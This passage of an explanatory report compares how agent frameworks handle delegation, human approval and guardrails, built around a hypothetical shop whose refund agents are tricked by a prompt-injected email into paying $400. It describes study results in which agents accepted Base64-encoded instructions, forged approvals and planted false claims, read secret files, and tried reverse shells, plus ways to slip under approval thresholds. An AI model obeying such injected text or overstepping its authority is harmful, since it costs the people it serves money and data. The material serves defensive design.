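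CrewAI's samples are looser than its default. In its main example of collaboration, a researcher, a writer and an editor all have delegation turned on. If a developer built the refund desk on that pattern, the reader could assign a refund directly to the payer and skip the planner. CrewAI suggests turning delegation off for specialists, but as an optional way to keep them focused and to prevent endless back-and-forth delegation. It also suggests writing rules about who should delegate what into an agent's backstory, but the model reads the backstory as text, so an injected instruction can compete with those rules. Once delegation is on, CrewAI has no default limit on the authority that goes with a task. Dantuluri and Sundi also found this gap in LangGraph and AutoGen.

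Leaving delegation off doesn't stop the $400 payment either. The framework still passes each task's output to the next, so the reader agent's sentence about a refund reaches the planner, and the planner's decision reaches the payer. The setting only prevents agents from assigning one another new tasks.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer can set an input filter, a function that edits what the next agent receives. One ready-made filter, remove_all_tools, strips tool calls and their results from the history. At the refund desk, if the reader fetched the email with a tool, this filter would hide the email from the payer but leave the reader's summary. If the email was the opening input of the run, the filter would leave both the email and the summary. Until version 0.13.0, a bug caused the filter to leave some items from MCP tools in the history, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*.

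Another option, nest_handoff_history, wraps the earlier conversation in a single message before the next agent sees it. OpenAI's *Run Config* describes it as an opt-in beta that is off by default while the company stabilises it, although it was briefly on by default before version 0.7.0. The message begins with a sentence explaining that what follows is the conversation between the user and the previous agent, which gives the next model some indication of where the text came from. But the whole message has the assistant's role, so the model would normally treat the user's words as coming from an agent.

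OpenAI had released version 0.26.0 by 24 November (OpenAI, 2026), thirteen minor versions after the one in the table. Developers using the latest release should check the history setting before relying on it.

### Testing what agents accept

Several of the twelve experiments in the November 2026 study by Lazer and colleagues test what agents accept from one another, in the same four frameworks and again with GPT-4o mini. The researchers gave the frameworks equivalent tasks, tools and attacks as far as the designs allowed. An attack counted as successful only if the forbidden effect happened, such as an unauthorized file appearing on the disk. It wasn't enough for an agent to accept a false claim.

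Two of the experiments separated a weak agent from a powerful one. In the first (E5), a decoder with no access to files received an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The decoder translated it, and the program passed the result straight to an executor that could create files. The executor created the file the attacker wanted in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In LangChain, the executor also called the file-creation tool, but a decoding error had changed the file name, so the researchers recorded a partial success. Withholding tools from the decoder didn't help, because the executor followed the instructions in the decoder's output.

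The second (E8) had a planner that could only read maintenance requests and an executor that could run shell commands. The planner sent the executor instructions in free text, and nothing checked them on the way. When a request vaguely asked for a remote maintenance session, the planner produced a harmless remote-login command and a simulated shell ran it. When a request explicitly asked for an outbound interactive shell, the planner produced a reverse shell command, which connects out to an attacker's machine and gives the attacker a command line. This command reached the executor in all four frameworks before a filter in front of the shell recognised and blocked it.

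The researchers correctly score E8 as blocked everywhere, but the agents had already accepted the request before the filter blocked it. The filter worked because reverse shells have recognisable patterns, which a $400 refund lacks because it looks like every other refund.

In E11, the attacker hid a request inside a legitimate project summary. The request named an action and a protected file, gave a justification and claimed administrative authority. An upstream agent extracted these details into a structured handoff for a downstream agent that could read files. Without an authorization check, the downstream agent in all four frameworks read the secret file and put its contents in the final report. In a second configuration, the program first checked whether the originating agent had the right to delegate such a request. It then removed the action and the file path, and either denied the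 downstream agent the file-reading tool or replaced the agent with one that lacked file-reading privileges, which kept the secret out of the report in all four frameworks.

E12 tested whether an outside attacker could forge a trusted reviewer's approval. The attacker's message was marked as untrusted and contained a made-up approval, with a request number and an authorization level, and an instruction to bypass verification. When the executor relied on the text alone, it created the unauthorized file in all four frameworks. In the protected version, a separate reviewer assessed each request and produced a record of the approved action, file name and request number, which a coordinator checked before anything ran. With these checks, the forged approvals failed in all four frameworks and legitimate requests still worked.

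In E11 and E12, all four cases without a check failed and all four with one succeeded. The results are this clean partly because the researchers built both versions. The protected version of E11 removes both the malicious request and the tool needed to carry it out, so the attack was unlikely to work, and readers can't tell which of the two changes was necessary. The researchers also report a single outcome for each version, not a failure rate over many attempts.

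GPT-4o mini is also an easy target, as Mellafe Zuvic found, and a current flagship would probably refuse more of these requests.

An agent may be more likely to act on a request from another agent than on the same request in a document. In the study's prompt injection tests, GPT-4o mini ignored text that claimed developer or system authority, but in E11 it acted on a claim of administrative authority that arrived in a handoff. The comparison is loose because the agents in the injection tests had instructions not to disclose confidential files, and the researchers describe no such instruction for E11.

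Lazer and colleagues rightly decline to rank the frameworks. They write that their protected versions included checks they had added themselves, so the results describe those versions and not guarantees that the frameworks provide. The unprotected versions aren't quite defaults either, since someone had to design the pipeline that forwarded the messages. E11 and E12 show that all four frameworks can support a check between agents, and that a team using this model can fail badly without one. The researchers did not test the OpenAI Agents SDK or CrewAI.

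### False facts

An attacker can use a false statement instead of an instruction. If the planner receives the message "A refund of $400 is due on the order", it may issue the refund. In E9, Lazer and colleagues inserted false claims into conversations on twelve operational topics. They worded the claims like notes between coworkers, such as recaps, handoff notes, emergency updates and post-incident reviews. Then they asked questions and measured how often the answers repeated the false claim.

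| Framework | Arrangement in the test | Repeated the false claim | Accuracy in clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Direct answer | 78.0% | 87.5% |
| LangGraph | Draft, then verification | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| AutoGen | Responder and critic | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| OpenClaw | Draft, then verification | 66.9% | 61.3% |

No framework produced the false statements without the inserted claims. The effect of inserting them lasted over three consecutive questions, with LangGraph's agents repeating the false claim in 91.7% to 95.8% of cases across the three.

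Reviewing the draft answer did not reliably help. LangGraph and AutoGen both had a review step, and both repeated the false claim more often than LangChain, which had none. The test used no stored records or retrieval, so the review step probably had little to compare the claim with except the conversation that already contained it. A shop that added a fourth agent to review the planner's decisions could have the same problem if that agent read only the reader's summary.

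OpenClaw's agents were also much less accurate in clean conversations, so their lower rate may only mean that they were worse at using what the conversation contained. All of these percentages depend on an automatic measure of whether two answers are similar in meaning, so small differences between frameworks don't mean much.

The researchers ran a related test (E10) with false records in long-term memory, and the agents repeated the false claims in 45.1% to 49.3% of cases. But with clean records they were right only 24% to 33% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how a working system would behave.

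It would be unfair to call E9 a simple malfunction, because an agent is supposed to use the conversation it receives, and a planner that doubted every summary would be useless to the shop. Lazer and colleagues treat the result as a problem of information integrity, separate from a failure of access control. The shop loses money only when another agent can act on the false claim without a check in between.

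### A check between the planner and the payer

The protected designs in E11 and E12 suggest what the shop could put there. The planner would produce a record with the order number, the amount and a request number. Ordinary code would take the record directly from the planner's output, so a line in an email beginning "Planner:" would not count. The code would give the payer access to issue_refund only after confirming that the planner may order refunds.

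This would stop a forged approval but not necessarily the $400 refund, because the record does come from the planner and the planner is allowed to order refunds. The check in E11 tested whether the originating agent had the right to make the request. At the shop, the refund passes if the planner counts as the origin, but fails if the code can trace the request back to the reader, which has no authority over money. Tracing it requires the framework or the developer to keep provenance attached to the text at each step, and neither the three text fields of CrewAI's delegation tool nor the transfer message of an OpenAI handoff does that.

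Where a check is placed matters as much as what it checks. Checks on the customer's first message and the final reply could both miss the summary, and some frameworks' guardrails skip the agents in between. Lazer and colleagues also used a supervising agent in the protected versions of AutoGen. But if the supervisor's decision is made by a model that reads the same messages, it can accept the same false summary.

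## When a person is asked to approve, and whether asking helps

The shop could also put a person between the planner and the payer. An employee who looked up the order would see that the shop owes the customer nothing and would stop the $400 payment. Every framework has some way to involve a person, but nearly all leave it off by default. There is also good evidence that people who get many approval requests accept almost all of them, including dangerous ones.

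### Approval, review and questions

A person can approve a tool call before it runs, review an output after the agent finishes it, or answer a question from the agent. Framework makers call all of these "human in the loop", so a developer comparing feature lists could easily mistake one for another. Only approval of the tool call is sure to come before the agent takes an action such as making a payment.

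CrewAI's human_input setting is mainly for reviewing an agent's work. According to *Human Input on Execution*, the developer sets it on a task, and the agent then prompts the user before delivering its final answer. In CrewAI's example, a person comments on a draft report and a blog post. This makes sense because a draft does no harm while it waits. But if the shop turned on human_input for the payer's task, the payer would call issue_refund and send the $400 before asking the employee to comment on its report of the refund.

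The setting would help more on the planner's task, because the employee would see the planner's decision before the payer started. The payer's model would still write the amount in the tool call without anyone approving it.

LangChain combines approvals and questions in one feature. *Human-in-the-loop* lists four decisions a reviewer can make about a paused call: approve it, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. Responding is meant for tools that exist only to ask the person something, and the model receives the answer as a successful result. If an employee responded to the refund request with "No, we don't owe this", the $400 would not go out, but the payer's model would receive the refusal marked as a success. LangChain warns developers not to use responses to deny actions.

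If the employee edited the refund from $400 down to $40, the model might try to pay the remaining $360 with a second call. LangChain therefore adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced its call on purpose, and recommends keeping edits small.

### What happens if the developer sets nothing

| Framework | Version and date | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.2, 2023–2024 | human_input_mode | The user-proxy agent asks a person at every turn; assistant agents never ask |
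| CrewAI | 2026 documentation | human_input, on a task | No review |
| LangGraph | 1.2.12 or later, 2026 | interrupt(), in the developer's code | No pause |
| LangChain | 1.4.6 or later, 2026 | Approval middleware | No approval |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 2026 documentation | needs_approval, on a tool | No approval |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Python, 2026; .NET 1.0.0-rc1, March 2026 | approval_mode (Python) or a wrapper (.NET), on a tool | No approval |
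| Google ADK | Python 1.14.0 or later | require_confirmation, on a tool | No approval |
| Strands Agents | 2026 documentation | HumanInTheLoop handler | No approval |
| Claude Agent SDK | Claude Code v2.1.302, November 2026 | Permission mode | Denies calls that need approval |

AutoGen 0.2, the oldest design in the table, requested human input most often. Its user-proxy agent stood in for the person and ran the code that the assistant wrote. By default, it prompted the person for input before each of its replies, and pressing Enter let it continue. A developer could turn off the prompts by setting human_input_mode to NEVER. The prompts were tied to turns in the conversation, not to particular tools.

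In Microsoft Agent Framework, approval_mode is either "always_require" or "never_require". *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* and Mintlify's *Tools API Reference* both give "never_require" as the default. The setting belongs to the tool, not the agent, which suits a team of agents. If the shop set issue_refund to "always_require" and later gave the tool to the reader agent by mistake, an employee would still get the approval request.

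In a comment in its sample code, Microsoft describes the setting "never_require" as "for sample brevity" and tells developers to use "always_require" in production. But "never_require" is also the framework's default, so deleting it from the sample would change nothing. The comment appears above a weather lookup, where following it would mean having a person approve every forecast request. Most developers would sensibly ignore it there, but they would then have to remember it when writing a tool that pays out money. One exception is the framework's built-in file tools, which Microsoft has since changed to ask for approval by default.

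The .NET version also runs tools automatically, according to Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework*, which covers release candidate 1. The tutorial says the framework has no ready-made approval component and shows how to build one, but Microsoft documents a wrapper, ApprovalRequiredAIFunction, that adds an approval requirement in one line of code.

Google's framework likewise runs a tool without confirmation unless the developer requires it, and Google's *Tool* reference for Kotlin lists the default as false. Google still labels the confirmation feature experimental. In TypeScript, the developer has to write the confirmation logic inside the tool.

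LangChain and Strands both require the developer to add a component before anyone is asked for approval, but the two components treat unlisted tools in opposite ways. In LangChain, the developer lists the tools that need approval, and any other tool is "auto-approved by default", according to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a handler that requests approval for every tool except those the developer has exempted. Suppose the shop sets up approval for issue_refund and later adds a tool for issuing store credit. With Strands, an employee would also have to approve the credit, whereas with LangChain it would go out without approval unless someone had added the new tool to the list.

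The Claude Agent SDK remains the strictest. According to Anthropic, its TypeScript version now also emits a warning listing the tools for which it skips the developer's canUseTool function because they are on the allowed list. The warning doesn't block anything or cover allow rules from settings files.

A developer who turns approval on also has to write the code that asks a person. Some samples leave this out. The example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* marks a tool for cancelling orders as needing approval, then loops over the pending requests and approves each one in code. Microsoft's tutorial sets the user's answer to True, with a comment telling the developer to replace it. Both shortcuts make the code easier to follow, but a company that copied either one unchanged would approve every request without asking anyone.

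### How a paused run waits and resumes

The employee may answer in ten seconds or on Monday morning, so the framework needs a way to stop without losing its place. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, this works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the framework checks whether that tool, or that particular call, needs approval.
2. If the run already holds a decision that covers the call, the framework uses it.
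3. Otherwise the run pauses and returns a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool and the arguments.
4. The developer's program turns the run into a saved state, which it can keep in a database or a queue.
5. Once a person has decided, the program records the decision and resumes the same run from the saved state.

The pause covers the whole run, including agents reached through a handoff and agents used as tools by other agents. If the planner calls the payer as a tool, the refund request still goes to the program that started the planner. However, OpenAI's hosted shell environments don't support approvals.

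A saved state contains whatever context the program gave the run, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. OpenAI also suggests storing a version number with it, in case someone changes the agents while the request is waiting for approval.

LangGraph saves the state under a thread ID and, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*, waits indefinitely. When the run resumes, the paused step starts again from the beginning. If that step emailed the customer to say a refund was under review before pausing for approval, the customer would get the email twice. LangGraph's samples keep the saved state in memory, where a restart would erase it, and LangChain recommends a database for production. Google's confirmation feature doesn't yet work with DatabaseSessionService or VertexAiSessionService, the obvious choices for a request that has to last overnight.

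Microsoft's framework ends the run when it needs a person's approval. It returns an approval request instead of an answer, and the program then starts a new run with the person's decision and the same session.

Approvals can also go wrong when several refunds are waiting at once. By default, LangChain collects all pending calls from one turn of the model into a single request and matches the answers to them by position. If the shop's screen sorted the refunds by amount and returned the answers in that order, the approval for a $12 refund could be applied to the $400 one. A newer mode gives each call its own ID, and LangChain plans to make it the default in the next major release. Even in this mode, if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, tools that have already run may still appear as pending, and answering again would run them twice.

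It is less clear what should happen when nobody answers. An audience member raised this in a live session on Microsoft's framework on 10 September 2026. *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) describes the sample its author wrote in response, which limits retries and waiting time. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, so that the action doesn't happen if the review times out. That seems right for refunds too, since making a customer wait a day is a much smaller problem than making a wrong payment.

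### How often people catch a dangerous action

All of this assumes that the person reads the request. The best evidence on whether people do comes from Claude Code. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

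The 97% is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. To test how people respond to an unsafe command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no effect).

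Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had allowed.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who keep getting requests stop reading them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but it might only bring the rate back to 17%.

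Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

These numbers should be read with caution. Anthropic studied its own product and had a commercial interest in the result: by its own figures, auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose and knew less about what a command might damage. Developers in their own projects would quite possibly catch more than 13.6%. The comparison of real sessions is weaker. It covers only flagged sessions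 from accounts that had agreed to data use, the users chose their own mode, and if the safety systems flag the two modes differently, the percentages aren't comparable. The findings also may not apply to a library for building refund desks, because Claude Code is a coding tool with a person at the keyboard.

Even so, test conditions would have to make a very large difference to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The classifier looks clearly better than a tired person at judging shell commands.

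The classifier is no guarantee either, since it let through 11% of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Another problem with frequent prompts is that people switch them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses approval altogether.

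Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default on every plan from v2.1.283 for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Programs built with the Claude Agent SDK still start in Manual mode.

### Which requests people read

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

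Participants could understand the requests, which were in plain language, and had a reason to pay attention, because more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. Someone approving a shell command in the middle of a coding session has neither advantage. But some of Yan's unrequested actions were fairly welcome. Of the 34 participants who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

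Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The exact differences are uncertain because the simulation involved no real money and Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended.

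Developers' own accounts of how they review requests are more flattering than the results of Anthropic's experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that people pay more attention when a request looks consequential.

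Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up rarely and each covers a whole piece of work, so people seem to review decisions more carefully when they are fewer and larger. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that users would spot a danger in a plan. Many rejections presumably mean that the user wanted the work done differently, and choosing to keep planning also counts as a rejection.

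Framework makers have mostly tackled fatigue by letting people approve in advance. In a post of 29 June, Microsoft (2026) describes repeated approval as "friction" and offers two kinds of standing approval, one for a tool with any arguments and one for a tool with exactly the same arguments. Neither fits refunds. An employee who chose the broad kind for a $12 refund would also approve the $400 one. The narrow kind would cover only another refund of the same amount on the same order, which would most likely be a mistake. OpenAI's framework can also remember an approval for the rest of a run, and Strands can remember one for a session if the developer allows it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as lasting preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue.

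### Approving refunds

Suppose the shop makes 200 refunds a day, 20 of them for more than $100, and an employee needs a minute to compare each request with its order.

If every call needs approval, the employee has more than three hours of checking a day. The $400 refund is one of the 200 calls, shown as a tool name, an order number and an amount, and nearly all the others are fine. The employee will catch the problem if they open the order, but if they have started clicking through, they will miss it and the shop's records will show that a person approved the payment.

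If only refunds above $100 need approval, checking takes 20 minutes. The employee still sees the $400 refund, now among 20 requests all large enough to be worth checking. The employee can also approve a legitimate $150 refund, which a fixed ceiling would block. OpenAI, LangChain and Google all let the developer write a condition like this. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* uses a reimbursement tool as its example and requires confirmation above 1,000, a threshold that would let the $400 refund through unchecked if a shop copied it.

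An attacker can get around an approval threshold by staying below it. Five emails that each obtain $95 cost the shop $475, and no employee sees any of them. The threshold limits only the size of each loss, so the shop would also need a limit on the total.

It also matters who approves. Google's TypeScript version of the example tells the user that amounts over 1,000 need a manager's approval, but the code checks only that someone confirmed, then reports that a manager approved. If the shop used that code in its customer chat, a customer could confirm their own refund.

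A better condition would compare the refund amount with what the shop owes on the order. Refunds that match would go out without approval, and the employee would see only the exceptions. LangChain also lets the developer generate the description the reviewer reads, so the request could state that the shop owes nothing on this order. The employee would get a few requests a day, each showing a reason to refuse, and could still approve a refund as goodwill.

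The developer would have to be careful about how the run resumes, because LangChain checks the condition again at that point. Suppose the employee rejects the $400 refund, but a colleague has meanwhile recorded a return on the order, so the shop's records now show that $400 is owed. The condition no longer requires approval, so LangChain ignores the rejection and runs issue_refund.

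## When automatic checks run and which agents they cover

A guardrail is an automatic check on an agent's input, output or tool calls. It can be a few lines of ordinary code or a call to a second, usually cheaper, model. Unlike the shop's employee, it doesn't tire after 50 refunds. But even a guardrail that recognises every improper refund can't prevent one unless it runs before the payment and covers the agent or tool that makes it. What the framework does when the check itself breaks also matters. Developers have to add guardrails themselves in the frameworks below, so the defaults discussed here govern how a guardrail behaves once it has been added.

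### Alongside the agent or before it

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an input guardrail works in three steps, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails* (March 2026):

1. The guardrail receives the same input as the agent.
2. Its function examines the input and returns a result, which includes whether a "tripwire" has triggered.
3. If the tripwire has triggered, the framework raises an error and halts the run.

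By default, the framework starts the guardrail and the agent at the same time, which minimizes delay. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the guardrail, which OpenAI suggests for those who "prefer safety and cost over latency".

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single agent at the refund desk reads the email and can also call issue_refund. The guardrail can detect the white text, but it takes 900 milliseconds. The times here are illustrative.

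| Time | Parallel (the default) | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The agent and the guardrail start | The guardrail starts |
| 450 ms | The model requests a $400 refund | The guardrail is still running |
| 600 ms | The refund completes | The guardrail is still running |
| 900 ms | The guardrail triggers and the run stops | The guardrail triggers and the agent never starts |

With the default setting, the shop loses the $400 even though its guardrail produced the right result. The program receives an error indicating that the guardrail was triggered, which a developer could easily take to mean that nothing happened.

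If the model had needed a full second to request the refund, the guardrail would have triggered first and the shop would have kept its money. A guardrail that works with one model can therefore fail with a faster one. *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, the release notes for the Python version of 5 February 2026, lists a fix that cancels the model's work when a parallel guardrail triggers. The fix can stop a model that is still working, but it can't reverse a refund.

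Blocking delays every legitimate request. If the agent needs 1,200 ms to answer a customer and the guardrail needs 900 ms, the customer waits 1,200 ms in parallel mode and 2,100 ms in blocking mode. Customers would never notice the extra 900 ms in an email, but in a phone call, nearly a second of extra silence before each answer would be annoying. Blocking doesn't cost more money, because the guardrail runs in both modes, and blocking saves the cost of running the main model whenever the guardrail triggers.

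The parallel default makes more sense for OpenAI's introductory example, in which people ask a customer-support agent to do their maths homework. If the guardrail finishes late there, the company wastes a little money running the model, but the same default applies when the agent can make payments.

OpenAI's TypeScript sample explicitly turns on blocking, but its Python sample doesn't set the option and so runs in parallel, according to an unofficial April 2026 copy of OpenAI's Python page, *Guardrails*. The TypeScript sample's guardrail also triggers when the user is not asking for homework help, so it would let homework requests through and block all others. The Korean edition, OpenAI's *가드레일*, from June 2026, has the same mistake and still gives parallel as the default. OpenAI's November guide has the test the right way round and still turns on blocking explicitly, which would be unnecessary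 if blocking had become the default.

### The agents in the middle

Using three agents also creates gaps in coverage. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a run, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. If the refund desk uses handoffs, the reader is first and the payer is last, so an input or output guardrail on the planner never runs. An input guardrail on the payer never runs either, although anyone reading the code would probably assume it protects the payments. OpenAI attaches these guardrails to agents because different agents tend to need different checks. This keeps related code together but makes the limit easy to miss.

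The payer's output guardrail does run, but only after the payer has finished. It could stop the shop from sending the customer a strange reply about a refund, but not from issuing the refund.

Even the reader's input guardrail may never examine the white text. The guardrail receives the email if the shop uses it as the input that starts the run. But if the run starts with "process the new emails" and the reader fetches them with a tool, the guardrail receives only those four words.

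For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect. A tool guardrail is attached to a tool and runs whichever agent calls it. It can check the arguments before the call or the result afterwards. It can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the run. On issue_refund, a few lines of code could look up the order, find that the shop owes nothing and reject the $400 refund. The tool waits for this check, but a database lookup normally takes only milliseconds.

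Tool guardrails also have gaps. According to the Python edition of *Guardrails*, they cover only function tools that the developer creates. They don't cover handoffs, hosted tools such as web search and remote MCP servers, or the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer. If the shop used a payment company's refund tool through OpenAI's hosted MCP connection, the developer could not attach the order check to it and would need another control, such as human approval. The lack of coverage for the shell tool is even more awkward because an agent can do so much with a shell.

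If the planner uses the payer as a tool, the developer can't attach a tool guardrail directly to that call either. The planner's request would reach the payer without that check, but a guardrail on issue_refund would still check the payment.

### Tasks, middleware and plugins

CrewAI attaches guardrails to tasks. According to CrewAI's *Tasks* (May 2026), a task guardrail checks the finished output before the next task begins. A guardrail on the planner's task could compare the proposed $400 refund with the order and stop it before the payer starts, but one on the payer's task would run after the payment.

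A guardrail on the payer's task could even make things worse. When the check fails, CrewAI sends the error back to the agent and has it retry up to three times by default. Retrying is sensible for a blog post that is over its word limit, but the payer might try to fix its report by calling issue_refund again. Unless the tool rejects duplicates, the shop could pay $400 more than once.

Developers can also write a CrewAI guardrail as a sentence, such as "the refund must be one the shop owes". CrewAI then has the agent's own model judge the output against that sentence. This is convenient for checking tone but a weak defence against prompt injection, because the same model that acted on the reader's summary also reviews the resulting decision. The `guardrail` setting takes one check and `guardrails` takes a list, and if a developer sets both, CrewAI ignores `guardrail`. A shop with an order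 check in `guardrail` could therefore disable it by accident when adding a list of style checks in `guardrails`.

LangChain's equivalent is middleware, code that the developer adds to an agent and that can run before or after the whole agent, or around each model call and tool call. If a check is placed before the whole agent, it runs once, at the start. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes an add-on that connects the company's guardrail library to LangChain and runs checks before and after every model call, including those between tool calls. These checks can examine an email that the reader has just fetched. For the refund, the developer would put the order check around the payer's tool calls. Each agent has its own list of middleware, so a check on the reader does not cover the payer.

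LangChain also has a ready-made check for personal information, such as card numbers. According to LangChain's *Guardrails* (November 2026), the check by default examines user messages but not the model's output or the results of tools. If a customer's email contained a card number and the reader fetched the email with a tool, the default check would leave the number in place, and it could end up in the summary.

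Checking output is harder when an agent streams its answer to the user as the model writes it, because a card number may arrive in two pieces. When the developer turns on output checking, LangChain 1.3.2 or later holds back the last 128 characters of each block of text until more arrives or the block ends. If a custom pattern matches something longer than 128 characters, its beginning can reach the user before the check recognises it.

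Google's ADK has the widest coverage of these designs. Its callbacks apply to a single agent, but a developer can register a plugin once on the program that runs the agents, and it will apply to every agent, model call and tool call in that program. ADK's *Plugins* (June 2026) recommends plugins over callbacks for security guardrails. One plugin with a check before each tool call would cover the payer and a fourth agent added next year. Plugins run before callbacks, so a check on a single agent can't pre-empt the general policy.

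The developer still has to write that check, because none of ADK's six prebuilt plugins is a guardrail. They retry failed tools, record analytics, trim the model's context, add global instructions, save files and keep logs. ADK's documentation also suggests writing checks into the tools themselves, such as one that limits a database tool to certain tables. This works in any framework, because a check inside issue_refund runs no matter how the tool is called.

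| Framework | Check | Version or date | When it runs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrail | June 2026 documentation | Alongside the agent | The first agent |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Output guardrail | June 2026 documentation | After the agent finishes | The last agent |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrail | June 2026 documentation | Before or after the call | The function tool it belongs to |
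| CrewAI | Task guardrail | May 2026 documentation | After the task, before the next one | The task it belongs to |
| LangChain | Middleware | November 2026 documentation | Where the developer places it | The agent it belongs to |
| Google ADK | Callback | June 2026 documentation | Where the developer places it | The agent it belongs to |
| Google ADK | Plugin | Python 1.7.0 or later | Where the developer places it | Every agent and tool under one runner |

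### When the check itself breaks

A guardrail that calls a model can break when the provider has an outage or retires the model, or when an API key expires. The framework then has to either continue without the check (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

OpenAI publishes a separate library, OpenAI Guardrails, with ready-made checks for things like jailbreaks and personal information. OpenAI labels the Python version a preview. If a check finds a violation, the library raises an error and blocks the request by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. But if the check can't run, for example because the developer gave an invalid model name, the library reports that the tripwire did not trigger, and the request continues.

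OpenAI's *Quickstart*, in a copy from February 2026, calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". Developers can set raise_guardrail_errors to True to turn on the stricter "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error when a check fails to run. The names match those used for electric door locks. When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can escape a fire, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. That safety reason doesn't apply to a refund check, and "fail open" would have been a clearer name because many developers will read "fail-safe" as a promise that the dangerous thing won't happen.

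An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Quickstart*, from November 2025, gives the same default, and OpenAI describes the same behaviour for TypeScript. OpenAI had moved the library's documentation to new sites by July 2026. There is no sign that the behaviour has changed, but the latest dated evidence for the default is from February, so developers who care about it would be safer setting the option explicitly.

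If the shop used the library to screen emails and the screening model was retired, every later email would pass. According to OpenAI, the TypeScript library's result does include a field for a check that failed to run and another for the error that caused it. But a program that only checks for violations wouldn't read those fields, and the shop might not notice for weeks. An attacker might also be able to cause the failure, perhaps with an email too long for the screening model to process.

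Failing open can be reasonable. If a company uses the library to filter rude messages in a busy chat service, a short outage of the filter is probably better than an outage of the whole service. Failing open is riskier for refunds. At 200 refunds a day around the clock, an hour's outage affects about eight of them. If the check fails closed, eight customers wait an hour, but if it fails open, the shop may send $400 to someone it owes nothing. The library's makers can't know which kind of program they are protecting, but failing open when the check should fail closed does much more harm than the reverse.

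OpenAI's current advice for cybersecurity work is to fail closed, the opposite of the library's default. OpenAI also recommends checking each call's target, arguments and calling identity against an approved scope, and separately limiting file and network access in case the review makes a mistake. The advice and the default concern different products, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a payment is as hard to reverse as many of the actions on OpenAI's cybersecurity list, and a developer who wants the same caution for refunds has to enable it.

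CrewAI is stricter when a check itself breaks. Its sample guardrails catch unexpected errors and report them as failed validation, so the output doesn't pass. According to CrewAI's test code, in a copy hosted on Glama, a task should raise an error if a guardrail that uses a model breaks and no retries remain.

LangChain leaves more to the developer, and one of its samples has a small flaw. The sample asks a second model to judge the agent's final reply and answer only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", then replaces the reply if the answer contains "UNSAFE". If the second model returned an empty answer or a refusal, the original reply would go to the customer unchanged. Replacing the reply unless the answer is exactly "SAFE" would fix this.

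## What happens when something fails

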